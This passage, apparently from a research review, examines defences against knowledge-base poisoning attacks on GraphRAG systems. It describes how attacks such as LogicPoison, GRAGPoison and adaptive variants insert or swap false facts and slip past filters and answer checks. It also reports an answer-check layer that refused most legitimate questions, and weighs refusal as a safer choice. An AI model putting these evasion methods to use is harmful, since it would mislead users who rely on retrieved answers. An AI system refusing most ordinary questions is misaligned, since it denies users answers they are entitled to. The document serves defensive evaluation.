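In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026), GPT-4o mini and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged 13,530 facts from three datasets. The models answered first from memory, then with web pages found through Google. The table gives the range of F1 scores on false triples. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.

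| Dataset | From memory | With web evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| DBpedia | 0.20 to 0.37 | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| YAGO | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

FactBench contains systematic errors created to test validators. For the other two datasets, experts checked samples from real graphs by hand. Very few of the YAGO facts are false, and this alone can sharply lower a validator's F1 score. Suppose a validator catches 90% of false triples and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. Its F1 is 0.90 if half the triples are false, but 0.15 if only 1% are.

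Voting among the four open models improved little, if at all, on the best single model. On FactBench with web evidence, the vote scored 0.89 and the best model scored 0.90. The models often made the same mistakes, especially when they read the same web pages.

Many of those mistakes were about places. Shami and colleagues had each model explain its errors, then grouped the explanations by topic. For Gemma 2 on DBpedia, 1,729 of 2,960 errors concerned geography or nationality. The grouping is rough because it relies on the models' own explanations, but it suggests that validators are weak on a kind of fact that LogicPoison changes.

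In *AgentKGV*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used false triples closer to a type-preserving swap. They replaced each true triple's tail with the most similar entity that appears as a tail of the same relation, which usually keeps the type. They excluded replacements that the dataset lists as true, but some of the remaining ones could be true facts missing from the dataset.

AgentKGV first decides whether it can judge the triple from memory. If not, it writes a search query, reads up to five documents, and then either gives a verdict or rewrites the query, with a limit of eight turns. Heo and colleagues trained AgentKGV's model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on successful queries and verdicts from a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and penalise every search after the first.

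The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false triples. The T-REx column covers general facts with relations that were rare in training. The last column covers 451 triples from an automatically built Korean company graph, and its false triples were real errors from extraction or the source documents. IRCoT is an earlier method that alternates between reasoning and searching.

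| Method | Searches per T-REx triple | T-REx | Company graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0 | 0.656 | 0.483 |
| One search | 1 | 0.777 | 0.392 |
| IRCoT | 5.39 | 0.834 | 0.511 |
| AgentKGV before training | 1.82 | 0.832 | 0.541 |
| AgentKGV after training | 1.63 | 0.871 | 0.608 |

The T-REx results are encouraging because the false triples were plausible and the model was small. The results on the company graph are much weaker. Random guessing would score about 0.47 on that graph, so the model's memory gave almost no help. On the false triples alone, the trained AgentKGV scored 0.422, compared with 0.40 for labelling every triple false.

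Models newer and larger than the ones in these two studies may remember more public facts, but not the contents of a company's internal documents.

### Where the validator looks

A validator that searches for evidence will probably expose a swap only if it reads documents the attacker hasn't changed. If AgentKGV searched for Ana's birthplace in a collection where the attacker had made the swap throughout, it would find sentences naming Oslo and accept the false triple.

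A separate knowledge graph avoids this. *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) describes a validator that looks up each entity in Wikidata, retrieves up to 20 relevant triples or paths, and can add five snippets from a Google search. It first looks for an exact match on the entity's name and, if that fails, takes the Wikidata entry with the closest meaning.

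The exact match should let this validator catch a uniform swap, because the name "Ana" in the swapped graph leads to the real Ana's entry, which still gives Porto. But the fallback could cause false alarms on private data, because an employee who isn't in Wikidata might match an unrelated person. The paper doesn't appear to cover hostile edits. It cautions that its set-up doesn't remove facts held in the model's memory or on public web pages, so a high score wouldn't carry over to facts found in neither.

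An outside graph can also lack the fact being checked. If Wikidata gives no birthplace for Ana, the validator will find no conflict. An attacker could also edit Wikidata itself, though the edit would be public and volunteers could reverse it.

For private facts, the best reference is often another record inside the organisation. A payroll database can confirm who works in which office, provided that it was not generated from the documents being tested and that an attacker would need a different password to change it.

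### Using a weak validator as an alarm

Even a validator that makes too many mistakes to judge individual edges might detect a uniform swap, because the swap changes so many edges at once. Take the validator that catches 90% of false triples and rejects 10% of true ones. On a clean graph it rejects 10% of edges. If a swap makes 30% of the edges false, it rejects

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34%.

In a random sample of 200 edges, the operator would expect 20 rejections before the attack and 68 after it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But altering 20 edges in a graph of 100,000 would raise the rejection rate from 10% to about 10.02%, which is too small a change to detect with a sample of this size.

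Nobody seems to have tested whether a rise in the validator's rejection rate would reveal LogicPoison. The operator would need to have measured the normal rate on a clean graph or on similar data. A sudden rise could also have an innocent cause, such as a batch of documents on a subject the validator handles badly.

Sampling also saves time. The open models that Shami and colleagues tested took 1.6 to 2.9 seconds to check each triple with web evidence. At two seconds each, checking 200 edges takes less than seven minutes, while checking 100,000 one after another takes about 56 hours.

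### Attaching a source to each edge

Outside sources help establish whether a fact is true. Provenance, the record of which document, author and version a fact came from, helps an operator find how a false fact got in. If (Ana, born_in, Oslo) turns out to be false, the operator can look up its source, inspect everything else from the same author, and remove it.

Wikidata attaches references to its statements to record their provenance, along with ranks for priority and qualifiers for context (*Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines*, 2025). A GraphRAG system could similarly store the supporting passage, the document's version number and the extraction date with each edge.

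The system can also pass this information to the answering model. Liang and colleagues tried a simple version by adding a sentence to each paragraph that rated its trustworthiness, with 5/5 for clean sources and 3/5 for questionable ones. On MuSiQue, this reduced GRAGPoison's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%, a far larger drop than with any other defence in their paper.

The result is closer to an upper limit than to what an operator should expect, because Liang and colleagues assigned the scores knowing which text was poisoned. A real operator wouldn't know which sources an attacker had used. Liang and colleagues don't report how the labels affected answers to clean questions, where a low score on an honest source could make the model ignore a true fact. Even with perfect labels, the attack succeeded on almost half of the questions.

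Credibility labels would probably do little against LogicPoison. Its attacker edits documents that the operator already trusts, so the false sentences would have the same 5/5 score as the true ones they replaced. A label written in plain text is also easy to forge. An attacker could end an injected paragraph with a sentence giving it 5/5, and the prompt would then contain two scores. The operator could prevent this by storing the score outside the text and filtering on it before passing any text to the model.

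### How merged descriptions lose their sources

Microsoft GraphRAG makes it harder to track where each fact came from because it merges an entity's descriptions into one summary. Suppose one document describes Ana as a director born in Porto, and an injected one says that new records show she was born in Oslo. The merged description might read, "Ana is a director born in Oslo, although older accounts give Porto."

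The system can list both documents beside this description, but the list doesn't show which one supplied which claim. A single trust score can't fit both claims either. If the honest document has a score of 5 and the injected one has a 3, an average of 4 overrates the false claim and underrates the true one.

To remove a bad document, the operator then has to delete its edges and rewrite every summary that drew on it. Deleting the edges alone leaves the words about Oslo in Ana's description, and those words may also have spread into the community reports.

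Keeping the original descriptions alongside the summary, each with its own source and version, would solve part of this problem. The system could then discard descriptions from a bad document and write a new summary from the rest. It could also require each sentence of a summary to cite the descriptions behind it, though the model that writes the summary can cite the wrong ones.

### Hashes and signatures

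A record of where each fact came from is only useful if the attacker can't rewrite it. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different hash. If an operator stores each document's hash somewhere the attacker can't reach, anyone can later recompute the hash and compare it with the stored one to check whether the document has changed.

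Hashing a graph needs an extra step, because two files can hold the same triples in different orders. RDF also allows blank nodes, which have no permanent name and may get a different temporary label each time a program saves the graph. In 2024, W3C published a standard method, RDF Dataset Canonicalization, that gives blank nodes consistent labels and puts the triples in a fixed order. Two files containing the same graph then produce the same hash.

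The hash has to cover the entities' names. A hash of the graph's shape alone would stay the same after a uniform swap, for the same reason that schema rules fail to detect one. With the names included, changing Porto to Oslo in a single triple changes the hash. A hash of the whole graph doesn't show which triple changed, so the operator also needs separate hashes for smaller parts, or a full copy to compare with.

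A digital signature also ties the hash to whoever holds a secret key. If an encyclopaedia's publisher signs each release, an attacker who alters the operator's copy can't produce a valid signature for the altered version. But the signature doesn't make the contents true. If an attacker edits an article before the release, the publisher will sign the false version along with everything else.

Hashes are less informative when a language model rebuilds the graph, because normal variation in extraction changes the hash even without tampering. The operator should therefore hash the documents before extraction and the stored graph after it. Edits to the text can then be detected from a changed document hash, and edits to the graph store from a graph hash that changes before the next rebuild without an authorised update.

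### Comparing with the last trusted snapshot

A snapshot is a full copy of the documents and the graph, made when the operator trusted them. Comparing it with the current version lists every change. The table shows what the comparison finds for some edits to the four-triple graph.

| Edit | Edges missing from the current graph | New edges |
|---|---|---|
| Porto and Oslo exchanged everywhere | 2 | 2 |
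| Ana and Ben exchanged everywhere | 4 | 4 |
| Ana and Ben exchanged on the directed_by edges only | 2 | 2 |
| Ana's birthplace deleted | 1 | 0 |
| Ben added as a second director of Film X | 0 | 1 |
| An editor corrects Film X's director from Ana to Ben | 1 | 1 |

This comparison detects any edit to the edges. If it finds no difference, the two graphs contain the same triples, so any answer that depends only on the triples must also be the same. GraphRAG systems also use descriptions, embeddings and text chunks, so the snapshot must include them too.

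A uniform swap should also leave a distinctive pattern in the list of changes. After the exchange of cities, Porto and Oslo have swapped all their edges. In LogicPoison's rings, each name takes over the facts of another name in the ring. Legitimate updates rarely do this. When a company changes its name, its facts move to the new name, but the old name doesn't take on another company's facts. A program could search the changes for such exchanges, although apparently no one has published a test of this.

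A selective swap has no such pattern. The last row of the table shows an honest correction that replaces one edge with another, and an attacker who replaced the same edge would leave the same record. The comparison shows that someone changed Film X's director, but the operator needs a source for the film's credits to tell whether the change was right.

A snapshot also can't help with a document that was false when the operator first admitted it, because the false text is part of the trusted copy and later comparisons show no change. If LogicPoison's attacker changes the collection before the operator takes the first snapshot, restoring that snapshot also restores the attacker's changes. New documents have no earlier version, so an injected article appears in the list as one addition among many legitimate ones.

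The same variation in extraction can hide real changes when the operator compares two graphs. The operator can avoid this by comparing the documents instead, then examining the edges extracted from the passages that changed.

### Approving changes before they reach the graph

Snapshots reveal an edit after it has happened, when the system may already have given wrong answers. An operator can instead hold each change in a queue until a second person or a program approves it.

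Limiting how many documents an account can change in a day would catch the broadest attacks. LogicPoison rewrites the names that appear in the most documents, so one account would suddenly edit a large part of the collection. Pausing any account after it changes, say, 1% of the documents in a day should stop the attack early. An attacker who knows the limit could work more slowly or use several accounts, but a partly finished swap leaves contradictions that the other checks can detect.

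Rules can also examine changes to the graph. A cardinality check on the finished graph won't catch an attacker who replaces Ana's birthplace, because she still has only one, but a check run before the update is saved can compare the old value with the new one. Birthplaces don't change, so the program can hold the new edge for review. It also has to remember deleted values, or the attacker could delete the old edge today and add the new one next month.

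The right rule depends on the relation. A company's headquarters can move, so the system could keep both addresses with the dates when each applied. If it always replaced the older value with the newer one, an attacker would only need to put a recent date on a false claim, as GRAGPoison and KEPo do. Always keeping the older value would reject every honest update. As a compromise, the system could accept a new headquarters only when an independent source confirms it, but this would delay true updates until such a source appears.

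Shami and colleagues note that an expert can take several minutes to check one triple by hand. At three minutes each, 1,000 changed edges would take 50 hours, so an operator might send reviewers only the changes to relations that should stay constant, or to entities that many questions depend on. The review queue should show the earlier version of a source passage next to the new one, because if the attacker edited the document behind an edge, the current version will support the false fact.

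## Layered defences, and what a low attack success rate shows

An operator can combine several defences so that one catches the edits another misses. But layers can duplicate or obstruct each other, which tests of single defences can't reveal. In the 2026 master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He registered hypotheses and pass marks before the first attack, then tested three layers in all eight combinations on a LightRAG system that answers questions about UK building regulations. This appears to be the most complete test so far of layered defences for GraphRAG.

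### The questions and the four attacks

A language model extracted 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations from the two long official documents in the collection. Most of the 150 questions asked for a value, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The system answered each question three times, because the model's answers vary.

An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's false value, contained none of the right values, and wasn't a refusal. On the clean collection, 89.6% of non-refusal answers were right, and none of the 450 responses met these criteria. The system's ordinary errors therefore don't inflate this success rate, whereas they do inflate LogicPoison's.

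All four attacks added documents. The text attack added passages that repeated the question and then stated the false value in the style of a regulation. With five passages per question, it succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions in at least two of the three tries. Even a single false passage always reached the model. Adding more raised the success rate because it increased the false passages' share of the cited references from about 22% to about 42%.

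The graph attack, adapted from GRAGPoison, targeted an entity that appears in more than one part of the regulations, such as hot water, and added text that gave the rule a conflicting scope. It succeeded on 22 questions, fewer than the text attack, which it was predicted to beat in the study's registered prediction. The difference falls short of the thesis's threshold for significance, so it isn't firm evidence that graph attacks are weaker. The graph attack also left out the claim that the false fact is newer, which Liang and colleagues had found to be the most effective part of GRAGPoison's wording.

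These figures depend heavily on the scoring rule. In the five-passage text attack, about 61% of answers lacked the right value, but only about 24% met the full rule for success. LogicPoison's string rule, which counts any response without the true answer as a success, is similar to the 61% measure. Its success rates of over 70% therefore can't be compared directly with 33 out of 150.

The third attack exposed a gap in the strict rule. It added fake notices of a 2026 amendment in three test cases, and all 18 resulting answers gave the false value as the current requirement. The rule counted none of them as successful attacks. One typical answer gave the true stair width of 800 mm as the 2019 figure, then said an amendment had changed it to 900 mm. This did not count as a success because the answer included the correct value, even though a builder who followed it would use 900 mm.

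The fourth attack came from an attacker who knew the defences.

### What each layer receives and does

The retrieval filter receives the candidate text chunks before the model sees them. It ranks each one by

score = α × similarity + β × trust − γ × outlier,

where α, β and γ are fixed weights. Trust depends on a manifest, a list of approved documents and their hashes. A chunk from a listed document with a matching hash gets a trust score of 2, and a chunk from an unlisted document gets −1. The outlier term penalises chunks that only one search route found, and near-duplicates of unusual length or style. The prompt has room for 20 chunks.

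The graph check takes the relations that LightRAG retrieved and compares any numbers in them with a table of 145 authoritative values, each stored with its subject, relation, unit and a comparison such as "at least". It deletes relations that contradict the table but doesn't change the text chunks.

The answer check uses an NLI model to compare each sentence of the finished answer with the cited evidence. If the model can't confirm a sentence, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original document.

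### What happened to the attacked questions

The thesis reports tests of all eight combinations against the graph attack, using 72 attacked questions and 78 untargeted ones. The table divides the 216 responses to attacked questions into four outcomes. The last column gives the share of untargeted questions that the system answered correctly in at least two of three tries. Some entries are calculated from other figures in the thesis.

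| Layers in use | Right | Attack succeeded | Otherwise wrong or incomplete | Refused | Untargeted questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0% | 89.7% |
| Filter | 85.6% | 2.3% | 12.0% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 44.9% | 16.7% | 38.4% | 0% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 4.6% | 18.5% | 72.2% | 15.4% |
| Filter and graph check | 84.3% | 1.9% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 91.0% |
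| Filter and answer check | 19.4% | 0% | 3.7% | 76.9% | 32.1% |
| Graph check and answer check | 6.9% | 4.6% | 19.9% | 68.5% | 17.9% |
| All three | 16.7% | 0% | 3.7% | 79.6% | 23.1% |

The pass mark was an attack success rate of no more than 7.9%, half the undefended rate. Six of the seven defended combinations met it. Four of those six included the answer check and refused 69% to 80% of the attacked questions.

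### How refusals lower the attack success rate

A refusal counts as a failed attack, so a system can lower its attack success rate by answering fewer questions. With the answer check alone, the rate fell from 15.7% to 4.6%. But the system gave only 60 answers to attacked questions, and the attack succeeded on 10 of them (16.7%), a share slightly above the undefended rate.

The answer check also rejected about 79% of responses to untargeted questions, compared with 72% for attacked ones, so there is no evidence here that it detected poisoned answers. Rejecting responses at random at a similar rate would have lowered the attack success rate by about as much.

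An untargeted rule like LogicPoison's counts refusals as successes, so refusals raise the measured attack success rate. In a later run, adding all three layers reduced the strict success rate from 15.7% to zero, but the share of responses without the right value rose from 52.8% to 88.4%. Under such an untargeted rule, this defence would seem to help the attacker.

Some attackers want the system to refuse to answer, and a defence that refuses most questions gives them that result. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks on text-based RAG in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and six of them have this aim.

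Refusing can still be the safer choice if a wrong answer could lead to deaths. The answer check reduced wrong or incomplete answers to attacked questions from 58% to 23%. But it also lowered accuracy on untargeted questions by 74 points, and few people would keep using an assistant that answers about one question in five.

Part of the problem was specific to this implementation. LightRAG cites whole files instead of passages, so the NLI model compared each sentence with many unrelated chunks and rarely found one that confirmed it. In the registered run, the model never reported a contradiction, and every refusal followed a "neutral" verdict, meaning the model could neither confirm nor reject the sentence. A system that cites exact passages might refuse far less often.

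Even with more precise citations, a false answer can pass the NLI check when a false document supports it. When the filter was off, 115 wrong answers passed the check, and 110 of them cited an injected passage. In a separate run of the text attack, the answering model's confidence ratings also failed as a warning, separating right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUC 0.49).

### What the provenance filter kept out

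The filter alone raised the share of correct answers to attacked questions from 42.1% to 85.6%, with no refusals. It worked by excluding unlisted documents, not by detecting false claims. In one defended run, the search returned about 55 injected chunks per attacked question, and none reached the prompt as text.

A separate test on the clean collection found no loss of accuracy. The result narrowly met the registered standard, because the data were consistent with a loss of up to 4.64 points and the limit was 5. One variant of the filter lost 32 points. Its outlier test differed only in using LightRAG's global search, which starts from relations, instead of its local search, which starts from entities. Every chunk in a clean collection has the same trust score, so the outlier penalty must have caused the loss. An operator could avoid that risk by using the manifest without the outlier test.

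The more likely drawback of a manifest is that it excludes genuine documents nobody has listed yet. To measure this, Yingyan He added a real 2026 amendment to the collection and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered three correctly without the amendment, 16 with it indexed and listed, and 17 with it indexed but unlisted. The filter therefore seemed to lose no correct answers to false positives.

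This happened because LightRAG had already extracted entities and relations from the unlisted amendment, and the filter doesn't inspect their descriptions, so the amendment's content leaked through. For 16 of the questions, the amendment had distinctive wording, which appeared in the graph descriptions for 14 of them and never in the text chunks.

False claims can also get past the filter through the graph descriptions. With the filter on, the attack still succeeded in five responses, none of which cited an injected chunk. In a later run, Yingyan He recorded the full prompt for two questions where this had happened and found the false claim in the graph descriptions every time. Two questions are too few to establish how often it happens. The filter can't check merged descriptions because they don't keep a source for each claim. The thesis therefore recommends checking documents before indexing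 them, which would keep false documents out of the graph but would also exclude genuine amendments until someone approves them.

### Why the graph check made no difference

Adding the graph check changed the share of right answers by −2.8 to +2.8 percentage points, depending on the other layers. The undefended system varied more than that across its three runs, from 38.9% to 47.2%, so the check had no measurable effect.

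Its table could settle only 67 of the 150 questions. The attack also targeted claims about where a rule applies and didn't need to contradict a number, so the check often had nothing to compare with the table. Even when the check deleted a false relation, the model could still receive the source passage as text. The result is weak evidence against checking a graph with trusted values, because this attack mostly avoided the facts the table covered.

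### Layers that change each other's effects

The filter raised the share of right answers by 43.5 points when used alone, but by only 14.8 points when the answer check was also on. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

14.8 − 43.5 = −28.7 points.

Much of this comes from refusals. With both layers on, the system answered only 23% of the attacked questions, so no more than 23% of its responses could be right. The filter still raised accuracy among the answered questions from 16.7% to 84.0%, but the answer check's refusals removed most of the benefit.

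The answer check did more harm with the filter on. It lowered the share of right answers by 37.5 points by itself and by 66.2 points with the filter, because more of the answers it withheld were right. Testing each layer alone would not have shown this. Testing every combination of three layers takes eight runs, compared with four for no defence and each layer alone.

Attacks can interact too. *GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined small changes to the user's question with deletions from the graph. The attacker deletes 5% of the triples retrieved for a question, starting with those that link the main entities of different documents. The score below, from 0 to 100, measures how well the system retrieved the supporting facts for HotpotQA questions.

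| Attack | Retrieval score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | |
| Reworded question | 37.9 | −0.4 |
| Deleted triples | 37.0 | −1.3 |
| Both | 31.3 | −7.0 |

The combined loss is about four times the sum of the separate losses. Tang and colleagues suggest that the graph normally helps the system recover evidence when a question is reworded, and that the deletions remove the routes it uses to do so. A defence tested against only one of these changes could look safer than it is.

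They also deleted triples at random as a comparison. Averaged over three datasets and three retrievers, answer quality was unchanged with one language model and slightly higher with another. Several defences covered earlier, including DMI-RAG and CS-RAG, were tested against random damage, which may be much easier to withstand than well-chosen edits. Tang and colleagues tested no defences, but propose checking where each triple came from and keeping alternative paths.

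### An attacker who knows the whole pipeline

The fourth attack on the building-regulation system had three versions, each aimed at a different layer. One rewrote the false text to look more relevant and less unusual to the filter. Another moved the false value to a quantity missing from the table of authoritative values, but a suitable quantity was found for only 32 of the 72 questions. The last placed a supporting sentence beside the false claim so that the answer check would accept it.

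None of the three versions did better than the ordinary graph attack. Even against an undefended system, they succeeded on 12.0%, 0.5% and 8.8% of responses, while the ordinary attack succeeded on 15.7%. Against the full defence, the filter removed every injected chunk because rewriting a document doesn't add it to the manifest. Text from the versions aimed at the other two layers therefore never reached those layers.

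A later run used only the answer check, with the filter switched off. Out of 213 responses (71 attacked questions, asked three times each), the system gave 5 answers under the ordinary attack, 17 under the version designed to pass the answer check, and 18 under the version designed for the filter. Since both versions produced similar increases, the increase can't be credited to tailoring the attack to the answer check.

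These results are weak evidence of how a determined attacker would fare. The attacker was supposed to submit text to the NLI model, read the verdict and revise, but the program never fed the verdicts back, so each version got only one attempt. The attacker also didn't exploit the graph descriptions. Someone who knew the filter ignores them could write a document that gets the extractor to copy its false claim into a description.

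Testing an attack against defences that don't fit it can be equally misleading. The attack in *Hop-Decayed Influence* edits the summaries, edges and stored scores that a GraphRAG system prepares in advance. The paper reports that over 99% of the edits evaded perplexity filtering and paraphrasing. This is unsurprising because a perplexity filter can't assess a changed number, and the paper acknowledges the mismatch. One version of the attack adds edges between entities with dissimilar meanings. An anomaly detector might well flag these edges, but the paper doesn't test one.

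### How the same layers might handle a swap

The building-regulation experiment covers one system, one answering model and one small collection. It tested the layers only against the graph attack, and none of its attacks swapped entities or edited an existing document. Results could differ in a collection that repeats its facts more often. When Zhang and colleagues expanded one dataset with many more texts containing the right answer, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 3%. A uniform swap would change the added texts too, so they would not protect against it.

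The designs of the three layers suggest how they would respond to LogicPoison, but these predictions are untested. If the attacker edits documents after the operator makes the manifest, their hashes no longer match. But the filter only ranks chunks against one another, so if the attacker has edited every document, every chunk loses the same amount of trust and the order stays the same. The operator would have to reject documents with the wrong hash instead of ranking them lower. A manifest or snapshot made after the attack would not reveal the edits.

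The answer check would probably accept the swapped facts, because the documents support them. The graph check might do better here than it did in the experiment, because its table is outside the corrupted collection. If an attacker swapped the names of two kinds of stair throughout the collection, the table would still list the original width for each name, so the retrieved relations would contradict it. The check would work only for facts in the table, and it would also have to remove the false text.

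A short search found no comparison of several graph-level defences against entity swaps and no paper that cites LogicPoison, though it could have missed recent work. Xiao and colleagues published LogicPoison at a conference in July 2026, so there has been little time for follow-up. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues published HoG-GRAG at the same conference, which may explain why neither team tested the other's work.

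### What a test against swaps should report

A fair test could reuse the design of the building-regulation experiment. Researchers would first run the system on the clean collection, with and without each defence, to record its ordinary errors, refusals and false alarms. They would then apply a uniform swap and a selective swap to the same collection. They would work out whether each swap changes the answer to each question, because some swaps don't.

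For every combination of defences, evaluators should report how many responses were right, gave the swapped answer, were wrong in another way, or were refusals. A single attack success rate can't separate these outcomes. Evaluators should also weight false alarms by how rarely attacks occur, as with HoG-GRAG's flags.

The attacker should then be able to run the defences, see which swaps they flag, and try again. The attacker should also be able to choose which entities to swap, because an attacker restricted to LogicPoison's frequent names can't look for pairs that fit a schema or get a normal anomaly score.

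Such a test would need more questions than the thesis used. With 72 attacked questions, an adaptive attack has to succeed on at least five more questions than the ordinary attack before the difference is statistically significant. A smaller gain could not be distinguished from chance, even if it came from a real weakness in the defence.
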